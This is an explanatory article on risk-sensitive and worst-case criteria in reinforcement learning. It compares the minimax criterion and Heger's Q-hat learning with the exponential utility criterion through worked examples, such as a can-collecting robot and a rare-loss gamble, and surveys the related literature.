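# Risk-sensitive and worst-case criteria in reinforcement learning, and how to choose between them

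## Why expected return is not enough when losses are rare

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment that gives it numerical rewards. The usual aim is to maximize the average total reward. Risk-sensitive and worst-case criteria are alternatives to that aim, and they exist because an agent with a good average can still cause a rare disaster. A delivery robot that saves a few seconds by driving along the edge of a drop may have the best average time in its fleet and still occasionally fall off.

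Four early proposals changed the objective. The minimax criterion, which Heger brought into reinforcement learning in 1994, rates a policy by the worst return it can produce. Exponential utility, from Howard and Matheson's 1972 work, gives returns more weight the worse they are. Heger's α-value ignores outcomes rarer than a chosen threshold and takes the worst of the rest. Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning, from 2003, gives some weight to the possibility that the agent's next action will be its worst one.

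### States, actions and returns

Nearly all of this work describes the environment as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

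Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when its battery is low, go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If a search on a low battery runs it flat, somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward is −3. The chapter leaves the probabilities as symbols, but we can assume some numbers. A successful search finds two cans and waiting brings one. A search on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and a search on a low battery runs it flat one time in ten.

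The return is the total reward of one run, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, but it also shrinks distant losses. With γ at 0.9, a loss of 90 that occurs fifty steps ahead lowers the return by less than 0.5.

Write V(s) for the highest expected return the agent can get starting from state s. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

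V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r + γV(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states, and r is the reward for that transition. For the can robot, with γ at 0.9, the solution gives a value of 16.48 with a high battery and 15.70 with a low one. On a low battery, searching is worth 15.70, waiting 15.13 and recharging 14.84, so the policy with the highest expected return never recharges. Under this policy, the battery dies in one low-battery search out of ten, and someone has to rescue the robot. That is acceptable if a rescue is really no worse than losing three cans.

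An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can learn these numbers from experience. Let Q(s, a) be its estimate of the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, adjusts the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the gap between the action's value as estimated from the latest step and the current estimate. The learning rate η sets the fraction of that gap each update closes. If the robot's estimates are already correct and η is 0.1, a successful search on a low battery raises the estimate for searching by about 0.04, and a flat battery lowers it by about 0.39. Nine successes cancel one failure, so the estimate stays where it is. In Q-learning, any rare loss counts only in proportion to its frequency.

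### One policy, many returns

The robot can follow the same policy on two days and need no rescues on the first and three on the second, so a policy produces a distribution of returns. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) argues that this distribution is fundamentally important, against the common practice of modelling only its expectation. The standard objective uses only the mean, E[R]. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) calls this risk-neutral control because it neglects the variance and every other feature of the distribution's shape.

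Even the full distribution of returns often doesn't show plainly which of two options is safer. In *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Law (2005) compares two actions that both have a mean reward of 100. One pays 300 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 50. The other pays 210 or 190, each with probability 0.2, and otherwise 33.3. Law considers the first action less risky because it has fewer possible outcomes and generally higher rewards. Its worst outcome is also better. But its standard deviation is 100, against about 82 for the second action, so measuring risk by spread would reverse the ranking.

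Someone has to choose a criterion, which is a rule that turns the distribution of returns under a policy into one number to maximise. The mean is one criterion among many. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) mentions the variance and the probability of a return below some threshold as other quantities that an agent can use once it has learned the full distribution.

The idea that a gamble may be worth less than its mean payout is much older than reinforcement learning. Law retells the St. Petersburg paradox, which Bernoulli presented in 1738. A player tosses a coin until it comes up heads and receives 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads is on toss n. The mean payout is infinite, but few people would pay a large sum to play. The paradox is usually resolved with a utility function, which lets the subjective worth of money grow more slowly than the amount. For example, if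 utility is the square root of the payout, a coin toss for 0 or 100 has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure 25.

That 25 is the certainty equivalent of the toss, the sure return that has the same value as the gamble under a given criterion. Certainty equivalents put different criteria on the same scale, whether or not those criteria use a utility function. Under expected return, the certainty equivalent is the mean, here 50. A criterion is risk-averse if its certainty equivalents are below the mean, and risk-seeking if they are above it.

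Law also notes that utility functions complicate problems with many steps. The utility of the total reward need not equal the sum of the utilities of the individual rewards. The Bellman equation adds up rewards one step at a time, so it does not automatically carry over to a new criterion.

### The rare-loss example

Option A pays 9 for certain. Option B pays 10, except that with probability 0.001 it pays −90. The mean of B is

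0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−90) = 9.90

and a risk-neutral agent takes B.

Choosing B is often reasonable. Someone who faces the choice a thousand times can expect a total of 9,900 from B and 9,000 from A. B falls behind only if it produces more than ten losses in the thousand runs, and the chance of that is about one in a hundred million. If the person can recover from each loss and keeps facing the same choice, taking A every time gives up about 9 per cent of the expected income.

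The comparison changes if the −90 stands for a wreck. Law observes that reinforcement learning normally takes place over many "reincarnations" of the agent, which real machines rarely get, and García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter that cannot recover on its own after a crash. If a loss on option B ends the operation for good, always taking A has the higher expected total for anyone who plans on 195 runs or more, because an early loss forfeits all later rewards. Expected return then favours the cautious option without any new criterion, provided that the designer has included the later runs in the problem. The designer could also raise the penalty, and the two options tie when it reaches −990.

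This is the best defence of expected return, and it fits what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. On this view, if an agent takes a gamble its designer dislikes, its rewards are wrong and the designer should correct them. But the correction requires roughly the right penalty and probability for the disaster, and both are hard to determine when the disaster is rare. An agent that tries option B a hundred times has a 90 per cent chance of never meeting the loss, in which case it will have seen only rewards of 10. Some people also accept −90 as the right value for the loss and 0.001 as the right probability but still do not want the gamble, so correcting the rewards would not address their objection.

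### Three sources of a bad outcome

The figure of 0.001 does not show where the loss comes from. The cause may be chance in an environment the designer fully understands (like the can robot's flat battery), an error in the model of the environment, or a failure to carry out a sound action that the agent chose.

*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates chance from model error by using two distributions. The first is the distribution of returns under fixed transition probabilities, and the second is the distribution of a state's value across all the transition probabilities that might be true. More data narrows the second distribution but not the first. In the rare-loss example, model error matters once the true probability of the loss exceeds 0.01, because option A then has the higher mean. This may not be clear from the records in time, since even at a probability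 of 0.01, there is about a one in twenty chance that 300 runs of option B include no losses.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with over sixty simulated tasks, models this kind of error as a change in the environment between training and use. For example, the torso of a simulated robot might lengthen from 0.3 to 0.5. A separate module simulates failures of execution, such as inaccurate hardware or a malfunction, by altering the chosen action before or while the robot performs it. Another module corrupts what the agent observes, a problem that none of the four early proposals addresses. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) models a harsher form of failed execution, in which the agent attempts one action but, with a fixed probability, an adversary's action replaces it. The paper relates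 this to the abrupt forces that can hit a robot at work.

Slips of known frequency need no special treatment. Sutton and Barto treat a robot's motors as part of the environment, so a motor that misfires once in a thousand moves only changes the transition probabilities. Slips remain a separate problem when nobody knows how often they will happen or where they will lead, or when the stray action comes from the agent itself, as when a learning agent tries random actions to explore.

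The cause of a loss affects what a designer can do about it. If option B loses through bad luck alone, the only protection is to accept a lower average return in exchange for better results in the worst cases. If the danger is a wrong model, it makes sense to look for a policy that does tolerably well under several models. If the danger is that the agent will take a wrong action by mistake, it should avoid states where one such action is fatal, even when the right action is obvious.

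### The 2015 grouping

The survey by García and Fernández has shaped how the field classifies these proposals. They separate methods that change the criterion from methods that change how the agent explores while it learns. They group the criteria as worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained (the highest expected return within set limits, for example on safety costs) and other, with no separate category for failed execution. They divide worst-case criteria into those for "inherent uncertainty", meaning chance, and those for "parameter uncertainty", meaning a wrong model. Minimax, the α-value and β-pessimistic Q-learning are all worst-case criteria for inherent uncertainty. Exponential utility falls under the risk-sensitive criterion, which García and Fernández define by a parameter that controls the desired level of risk.

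Some of these placements look odd. The α-value is what finance calls value-at-risk, yet García and Fernández list value-at-risk under "other". β-pessimistic Q-learning has an adjustable parameter, as exponential utility does, and its pessimism concerns the agent's own next action more than randomness in the environment. They also cite 2012 work by Osogami and by Moldovan and Abbeel, which found that maximising exponential utility is equivalent to a worst-case problem over models, a result that connects the two main headings.

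Later surveys have nevertheless kept the four headings. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) both repeat them and then concentrate on constraints. What the headings cover has changed a little. Kushwaha and colleagues put conditional value-at-risk, the mean of the worst share of returns, under risk-sensitive criteria, whereas García and Fernández discussed it among the "other" ones.

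The grouping is useful for organizing the proposals, but a designer choosing a criterion also needs to know whether the three worst-case proposals respond in the same way to a loss such as option B's, and whether exponential utility is fundamentally different from them. The surveys repeat the headings without settling whether they reflect a real relation between the proposals.

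## The minimax criterion and Heger's Q̂-learning

Under the minimax criterion, the best policy is the one whose worst possible return is highest. In the rare-loss example, the worst result is 9 for option A and −90 for option B. These are also the options' certainty equivalents, so a minimax agent takes A and gives up 0.90 per run on average.

Under the minimax criterion, an outcome's probability matters only in whether it is zero. Option B would still be worth −90 if the loss had a probability of one in a trillion, or if the usual payout were 10,000 instead of 10. A minimax agent would even accept a certain loss of 89 to avoid option B. Repeating the choice makes no difference, because the worst outcome of a thousand runs of B is a thousand losses.

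Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the criterion to tasks with many steps. The Bellman equation changes in one place. Instead of averaging over the possible next states, it takes the worst of them:

V(s) = max over a of min over s′ of [ r + γV(s′) ]

The minimum covers every next state s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0. The equation carries over to this criterion because the worst possible run from a state is a bad step followed by the worst possible run from the state it leads to. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem "Worst Path RL" and show that the equation gives the minimum possible total reward of the whole run.

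### Wald's rule

The minimax criterion comes from statistics. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proposed that someone who does not know which state the world is in, and cannot assign probabilities to the possible states, should choose the decision whose worst expected loss is smallest. Suppose a doctor cannot tell which of two fatal diseases a patient has. Drug X cures 90 per cent of patients with the first disease and 20 per cent with the second. Drug Y cures 60 and 50 per cent. Wald's rule selects Y, which cures at least half the patients whichever disease they have.

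Wald took the worst case over the unknown disease but averaged over the chance outcomes of individual patients. Heger's criterion takes the worst case over those chance outcomes too, even when the agent knows the odds exactly. Either drug can fail, so if failure is equally bad with both, they are equal under this criterion.

Heger wrote in terms of costs, so an agent that minimizes its maximum cost follows a minimax rule. With rewards, the same rule becomes maximin, the name Law uses, but it is called minimax in most of the reinforcement learning literature either way.

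### What the worst case costs

Heger illustrated the criterion with a problem with three states and two policies, which García and Fernández reproduce. The first policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst return of 44 + 2γ. The second has 310 + 2γ for both. A risk-neutral agent picks the first policy and a minimax agent picks the second. The minimax agent's expected return is 1 lower, but its worst return is 266 higher.

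Most people would probably make that trade, but this example favors minimax. The agent would make the same choice if the first policy had an expected return of 3,110, or if its worst return were 309 instead of 44, because the criterion doesn't weigh the average against the worst case.

The can-collecting robot is an example of this over many steps. The table gives the returns of three policies, starting from a high battery with γ = 0.9. All three search when the battery is high.

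| When the battery is low | Expected return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 16.48 | −3.68 |
| Recharge | 13.79 | 10.53 |
| Wait for cans | 11.82 | 11.00 |

The risk-neutral robot always searches. Its return is worst when every search on a high battery drains it and every search on a low battery runs it flat. The probability that this goes on for twenty steps is about one in ten trillion.

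Under the minimax policy, the robot searches until its battery is low and then waits forever for people to bring it cans. If it recharged instead, its battery would also never go flat, so it would never need a rescue, and its expected return would be 1.97 higher. But in the worst case it could search only once after each recharge, and its return would be 0.47 lower than if it kept waiting.

### The Q̂ update

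An agent that does not know which transitions are possible has to find out. Heger's Q̂-learning (read "Q-hat") is the minimax counterpart of Q-learning. After each step the agent applies

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) )

The second term is the action's value estimated from the latest step alone. It replaces the current estimate only if it is lower.

For the can robot, no reward exceeds 2, so no return can exceed 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Suppose all the estimates start at 20 and the robot begins with a low battery.

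| Step | What happens | Value judged from this step | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low: searches, finds two cans | 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | Low: waits, gets one can | 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 | 20 | 19 |
| 3 | Low: searches, battery dies, rescue | −3 + 0.9 × 20 = 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | High: searches, battery now low | 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | Low: recharges | 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 20 | 18 |
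| 6 | High: searches, battery now low | 2 + 0.9 × 19 = 19.1 | 20 | 19.1 |
| 7 | Low: searches, finds two cans | 2 + 0.9 × 19 = 19.1 | 15 | 15 |

In step 4 the best estimate for a low battery is still 20, because the robot has not yet tried recharging. By step 6 it has dropped to 19, the estimate for waiting. The successful search in step 7 does not raise the estimate that the failure in step 3 lowered, and no number of successes would. In ordinary Q-learning, nine successes would offset that failure.

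If the robot keeps trying every action in both battery states, the estimates fall towards the true worst-case values. When the battery is high, these are 11 for searching and 10.9 for waiting. When it is low, they are 10 for waiting, 9.9 for recharging and 6.9 for searching.

The estimates can only fall, so they have to start high. If they had started at 0, the first can collected while waiting would have given a value of 1, but the update keeps the minimum of 0 and 1, which is 0. Every estimate would have stayed at 0 except the one for searching on a low battery, which would have dropped to −3. On a high battery, the robot would then have no reason to prefer searching to waiting. Starting high also keeps the estimates from falling below the true worst-case values. As long as they are all at or above those values, the value computed from any step is too, because the next state the agent reaches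 is at least as good as the worst one it could have reached.

Law describes the Q̂ value as essentially a lower bound on value, which is true of the final values. During learning, however, the estimates lie above the worst case, so they are not guarantees.

Q-learning needs a learning rate because it has to blend many samples to estimate an average. Q̂-learning doesn't need one because it tracks a minimum, and one bad transition is enough to lower the estimate. The agent may still have to meet the same transition many times, because each update relies on the current estimate for the next state, which may be too high. In the table, a search that drained the battery was worth 20 in step 4 and 19.1 in step 6, but its true worst-case value is 11. The agent never has to experience the worst possible run from start to finish, however, because the updates combine transitions from separate runs.

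Q̂-learning never corrects an estimate that a data error has made too low. Suppose a faulty sensor once reports a reward of −300 for waiting on a low battery. The Q̂ estimate for waiting drops below −280 and stays there, however many cans people bring the robot afterwards. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same error would lower an ordinary Q-learning estimate by about 30, and fifty normal waits would remove all but half a per cent of that. An error that only makes a transition look too good is harmless, provided that the agent sees the transition correctly some other time. Q̂-learning also cannot respond to an improvement. If engineers fit a better battery, the robot will go on avoiding searches because of the old one.

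### Rare events still take a long time to learn

The probability of an action's worst outcome does not affect the action's minimax value, but it does affect how long an agent needs to discover that outcome. An event with a probability of 0.001 has a 95 per cent chance of occurring at least once in about 3,000 tries. If 1,000 different actions each have one such event, the agent needs about 9,900 tries of each action to have the same chance of seeing all the events.

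Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, worked out how fast this cost grows. They assume a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action on request. Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for every pair, notes which next states have appeared, and solves the minimax Bellman equation as if those were the only possible ones. With S states, A actions and a smallest nonzero transition probability of p_min, the number of samples it needs is of the order of

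S × A / p_min

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than this order on every problem. The figure does not depend on the discount factor or on how accurate the answer has to be. Under expected return, by contrast, halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of samples. A minimax learner that has seen every possible next state has the exact answer (if the rewards are known), and one that has missed an important one may be badly wrong.

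An agent seldom knows p_min, so it cannot tell when it has seen enough. For example, a thousand safe landings are consistent with an action that never fails and with one that fails once in ten thousand attempts. Du and colleagues give an algorithm, MaxWP, whose total shortfall in worst-case return stays below a fixed limit however many episodes it runs. But they leave open the problem of when to stop and trust the current policy, which they note is hard because the usual confidence intervals are not available for a minimum.

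This matters most when the agent learns while in use. In the rare-loss example, if both estimates start at 10 and the agent always picks the option with the higher estimate, one try of option A lowers its estimate to 9. Option B keeps giving a reward of 10, so its estimate stays at 10 and the agent keeps choosing it until the loss occurs, after 1,000 runs on average. The agent then switches to A permanently. If the −90 represents a wreck, the agent has to have one before it learns to avoid option B.

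García and Fernández point out that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad, so it needs outside knowledge to avoid such states entirely. For Q̂-learning, that knowledge comes from a simulator, a record of past accidents or a designer who lists the possible failures in advance. A designer who can produce a complete list can solve the minimax Bellman equation directly, without learning.

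### Convergence and approximate values

The theory is well developed when the agent can store a separate estimate for every state and action. Heger presented Q̂-learning as an algorithm that finds the policies with the best worst case. Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, later proved a general theorem that covers risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, ordinary Q-learning and games between several agents. An agent updates its estimates one at a time, in an order that depends on its experience. The theorem reduces the question of whether these updates converge to the easier question of whether updating all the estimates together converges.

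Large problems have too many states for a table, so the agent has to approximate the values, for example with a neural network. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, asked how much performance suffers when an agent acts on approximate values, and extended earlier results for expected return to minimax problems. The standard bound for expected return says that if every state's value is within ε of the truth, an agent that picks the best-looking action at each step loses at most

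2γε / (1 − γ)

The same argument works for minimax. It requires only that combining the values of the next states doesn't increase the maximum error, which holds for a minimum as well as an average. But the guarantee is loose. With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.5 in the can robot's values allows a loss of up to 9, when the best worst-case return from a high battery is only 11.

The bound also takes the size of the error as given, and Q̂-learning can make that error large. García and Fernández mention 1998 results by Jiang and colleagues on the convergence of Q̂-learning with state aggregation, in which groups of similar states share one estimate. Since the update keeps the worst value so far, a shared estimate reflects the worst state in the group. If a robot's map groups a square at the edge of a drop with the safe square beside it, both are treated as equally dangerous. The estimates may therefore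 converge to values that are much too pessimistic.

### When any failure is intolerable

The usual objection to minimax is that it gives full weight to severe but extremely rare events that may never occur. García and Fernández call the criterion too restrictive for this reason, as does Law. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) arrives at the same Bellman equation by allowing a large enough error in the transition probabilities, and calls an allowance that large "overly pessimistic".

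In practice, designers soften the criterion by leaving very unlikely events out of the model. Nobody includes a meteorite strike in the model of a delivery robot, although its probability is not zero. Which risks count then depends on the designer's choices rather than on the criterion, and those choices may be hard to find afterwards. Even a transition with a probability of one in a billion can determine the whole policy if the designer includes it.

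Some tasks do call for a policy that cannot fail. Du and colleagues suggest clinical treatment planning, where the worst case can be disastrous. If at least one policy rules out failure, minimax has an advantage over expected return with a corrected penalty. The designer does not need to know how likely the failure is or exactly how bad it would be, and only has to set the penalty high enough that any run with a failure scores below the worst run of the safe policy. A crane controller that can keep its load steady in any wind up to a stated limit is a good candidate for minimax. So is a program that plays against an opponent, since the opponent will deliberately look for the reply that is worst for the program. According to Law, Gaskett thought that such adversarial games were the only suitable use.

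Clinical treatment seems a much worse fit, because few treatments rule out death. Suppose the doctor with two drugs has a patient who is certain to die if untreated. Death counts as −100 and taking either drug as −1. The worst return is −101 with either drug and −100 with no drug, so the minimax choice is to leave the patient untreated, even if a drug cures 99 per cent of patients. In Gaskett's experiment with Q̂-learning beside a cliff, the agent similarly jumped off at the start because every route might end in a fall anyway.

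One possible repair is to break ties by expected return. If the drugs are free, this helps, because all three choices have a worst return of −100 and the doctor can pick the one that cures the most patients. If the drugs cost even 0.01, the tie disappears and the patient goes untreated again. A designer considering minimax should therefore first check whether any available policy rules out the disaster. If none does, the ranking depends on incidental differences between the worst cases, and the probability of the disaster has no effect on the choice, even though that probability is what the agent can still influence.

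## The exponential criterion

Unlike minimax, the exponential criterion accounts for the probability of a loss. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to decisions with many steps. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, credit that paper with starting the field and naming it "risk-sensitive".

The criterion gives a return R the utility −exp(−θR), where θ is above 0. Each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before, and a larger θ makes the extra utility shrink faster. The certainty equivalent c must have the same utility as the gamble:

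exp(−θc) = E[exp(−θR)]

Solving for c gives

c = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θR)]

Many papers call this quantity, or its negative, the entropic risk measure. For option B in the rare-loss example it comes to

c = 10 − (1/θ) log(0.999 + 0.001 exp(100θ))

Option A is worth 9 whatever θ is, so the agent switches from B to A when θ reaches about 0.036.

| θ | Certainty equivalent of B | Mean minus (θ/2) × variance |
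|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.83 | 9.85 |
| 0.02 | 9.68 | 9.80 |
| 0.0364 | 9.00 | 9.72 |
| 0.05 | 7.25 | 9.65 |
| 0.1 | −21.37 | 9.40 |

### More than a penalty on variance

The last column comes from expanding the certainty equivalent in powers of θ:

c = E[R] − (θ/2) Var[R] + (θ²/6) E[(R − E[R])³] − …

When θ is small enough, the first two terms dominate and the exponential criterion is approximately a penalty on variance. People often describe it that way, but the description is badly wrong for rare losses. An agent that subtracted only the variance term would keep choosing B until θ reached 0.18, five times the true switching point. At the true switching point, B's certainty equivalent is 0.90 below its mean. Variance accounts for only 0.18 of that 0.90, and the third and higher moments account for the rest.

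The third moment distinguishes rare large losses from rare large gains, which the variance cannot do. A gamble that pays 109.8 with probability 0.001 and 9.8 otherwise has the same mean and variance as option B, but its rare outcome is a large gain. At θ = 0.0364 its certainty equivalent is 9.83, compared with 9.00 for B.

The weight on an outcome is exp(−θR), so it grows exponentially with the size of a loss. At the switching point, a return of −90 has 38 times the weight of a return of 10, and a return of −190 would have about 1,450 times the weight. Making the loss rarer has a much weaker effect. If the loss had a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the agent would still switch to A at a θ of about 0.065.

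### Constant risk aversion

Under the exponential criterion, adding 1,000 to every outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by exactly 1,000, because the factor exp(−1000θ) comes out of the expectation. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the gambler's existing wealth has no effect on the choice. Most utility functions lack this property. Under a square-root utility, a coin toss for 0 or 100 is worth 25 to someone who has nothing, but 49.40 to someone who already has 1,000.

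Constant risk aversion suits a robot if the reward it has already collected doesn't make a crash any less harmful. It suits a company near bankruptcy less well, because a loss that the company could absorb in a good year may bankrupt it in a bad one.

The exponential criterion also ranks two gambles the same way whether each is run once or many times independently, because the certainty equivalent of a sum of independent gambles is the sum of their certainty equivalents. At θ = 0.04, one run of B is worth 8.69 and a thousand runs are worth 8,695, so the agent prefers the 9,000 it would get from a thousand runs of A, even though B's total is almost certain to be higher. The criterion therefore cannot represent the preferences of someone who would refuse a single run of B but accept a thousand.

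The effect of a given θ depends on the unit of reward. An agent with θ = 0.01 chooses B. If an engineer multiplies all the rewards by ten, perhaps to make training smoother, the same agent chooses A, because rescaling has the same effect as raising θ to 0.1. To keep the original behaviour, the engineer has to divide θ by ten.

### Why the criterion works step by step

Utility functions usually complicate problems with many steps, but the exponential of a total reward splits into a product:

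exp(−θ(r₁ + r₂ + …)) = exp(−θr₁) × exp(−θ(r₂ + …))

Let W(s) be the lowest value of E[exp(−θR)] that the agent can achieve from state s. Lower is better here, because of the minus sign in the utility. Without discounting, the product gives

W(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θr) W(s′)

Converting back to certainty equivalents, with V(s) = −(1/θ) log W(s), gives a counterpart of the Bellman equation:

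V(s) = max over a of −(1/θ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θ[ r + V(s′) ])

In a task with a fixed number of steps, the agent can plan backwards from the last step, as Howard and Matheson did. It does not need to keep track of what it has already earned, because past rewards multiply the W of every available action by the same factor and so cannot change which action is best. An agent with a square-root utility would have to keep track of its earnings.

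### Discounting makes the caution fade

With a discount factor, the return is r + γR′, where R′ is the return from the next state onwards. The exponential still splits into a product, but the second factor becomes exp(−θγR′). The agent therefore judges everything after the first step with a risk aversion of θγ, and at step t it acts with a risk aversion of

θγᵗ

With γ = 0.95, less than 8 per cent of the original θ remains after 50 steps. Suppose an agent with this discount factor and θ = 0.1 faces the choice between A and B at every step, and the run continues after a loss. The agent picks A the first twenty times and B after that.

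Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through an example from Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976). Every second step, the agent chooses between two gambles. One pays 0 or 4 with equal probability. The other pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The first has the higher mean, 2 against 1.4, but the second, safer gamble never pays 0. With γ = 0.5 and θ = 1, the best policy is to take the safer gamble once and the riskier one from then on. Its certainty equivalent is 1.64, compared with 1.53 for always taking the safer gamble and 1.21 for always taking the riskier one. Jaquette proved that with finitely many states, the best policy stops changing after some point.

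The agent is also inconsistent over time. If it solved the problem again at its second choice, with θ reset to 1, it would take the safer gamble instead of the riskier one it had planned to take.

Whether this is a defect depends on why the designer discounts. If γ represents interest, a loss far in the future is smaller in today's money, and an agent with constant absolute risk aversion should worry less about smaller stakes. But designers often discount only to keep the sum of rewards finite. In that case, a wreck on the fiftieth day is as bad as one on the first, and the robot has no reason to become bolder over time.

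### Keeping θ constant

One remedy is to apply the criterion again at every step with the same θ, which turns it from a static criterion into a nested one:

V(s) = max over a of −(1/θ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θ[ r + γV(s′) ])

The best policy no longer depends on the time. In Jaquette's example, the agent takes the safer gamble every time. For the can-collecting robot with γ = 0.9, the best action on a low battery is to search if θ is below about 0.43, to recharge if θ is between 0.43 and about 6.2, and to wait for cans if θ is higher. Searching is the risk-neutral choice, and waiting is the minimax one. Under the static criterion, a robot that started out recharging would eventually switch to searching.

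But the nested value is harder to interpret. It is not the certainty equivalent of the total return, so a designer cannot calculate it from past returns alone.

Another remedy is to drop discounting and look at the long-run average. Howard and Matheson did this for tasks with no end, with a method that finds the policy with the highest certainty equivalent per step:

λ = limit of −(1/(θT)) log E[exp(−θ(r₁ + … + r_T))] as T grows

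They assumed that the agent can get from any state to any other under every fixed policy. This excludes permanent losses, such as a wreck that cannot be repaired, which are often the losses that matter most.

In tasks that always end, such as a single delivery, the agent can simply add up the rewards without discounting them. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, favour this approach because many tasks in robotics and games offer no natural reason to discount. But the total's certainty equivalent can be minus infinity even when its mean is finite.

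### When the criterion becomes infinite

Suppose a robot is stuck in mud. Each step there gives a reward of −1, and at the end of each step the robot has a one in ten chance of getting free, which ends the episode. Its expected return is −10. The probability of still being stuck falls by a factor of 0.9 per step, while the weight on the accumulated loss grows by a factor of exp(θ). If the product of these factors is 1 or more, the expectation in the exponential criterion is infinite. The critical value of θ is therefore −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The certainty equivalent is −13.4 at θ = 0.05 and −30.3 at θ = 0.1, and it is minus infinity at or above the critical value.

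Averaging over time does not fully solve this problem. With θ = 0.2, the robot's long-run value per step is −0.47 if it starts in the mud and 0 if it starts outside, even though the robot is certain to get free eventually. Under expected return, the average would be 0 in both cases.

The certainty equivalent is minus infinity for every positive θ when the probability of a large loss falls more slowly than any exponential. This can happen even when the mean and variance are small. For example, if the probability of losing more than x is 1/x³ for all x above 1, the mean loss is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75. The criterion cannot rank two policies that both carry such losses. A designer can make the values finite by assuming a largest possible loss, but that assumption may then largely determine the result.

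With discounting and bounded rewards, the certainty equivalent is always finite.

### Learning the exponentials

When an agent does not know the transition probabilities, the exponential criterion is harder to estimate from samples because the logarithm is outside the expectation. A single transition gives an unbiased estimate in ordinary Q-learning, but taking the logarithm of a single sampled exponential gives a biased one, because the average of the logarithms differs from the logarithm of the average.

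Borkar (2002), in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, gave an algorithm that converges to the right answer with probability one. Sassone and Pang (2026), in *Two-timescale variational Q-learning for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains*, write it out for the long-run average. The agent learns the exponentials themselves and takes logarithms only at the end. In terms of rewards, the update is

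W(s, a) ← W(s, a) + η [ exp(−θr) min over a′ of W(s′, a′) / W(s₀, a₀) − W(s, a) ]

The pair (s₀, a₀) is an arbitrary reference point. Dividing by its value keeps the estimates from growing or shrinking without limit, and W(s₀, a₀) converges to exp(−θλ), which gives the best value per step.

Sassone and Pang warn that both the exponential and the division can magnify errors during learning. Option B shows how serious the exponential's effect can be. B has only one step, so the update needs no next state or division. With θ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the agent's estimate corresponds to a certainty equivalent of 10 before it meets a loss. One loss sends this to −67, and after a hundred normal payouts it is back to 9.4, while the true value is −21.4. A much smaller learning rate would steady the estimate but slow learning.

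Sassone and Pang's own algorithm works with logarithms and keeps a second, faster-moving estimate of how the exponential weights shift the transition probabilities. It also has to record how often each transition occurs. In simulations of a single-server queue, the algorithm had smaller and less variable errors than Borkar's, especially in short runs.

The exponential causes similar trouble when training neural networks. Granados and Pacheco, in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, say that earlier methods were limited to simple tasks because their updates were noisy and numerically unstable. On one such task, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The risk-neutral agent performed considerably worse when the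 length changed, and the exponential criterion made the agent more robust. This fits another interpretation of the criterion, as an allowance for errors in the model.

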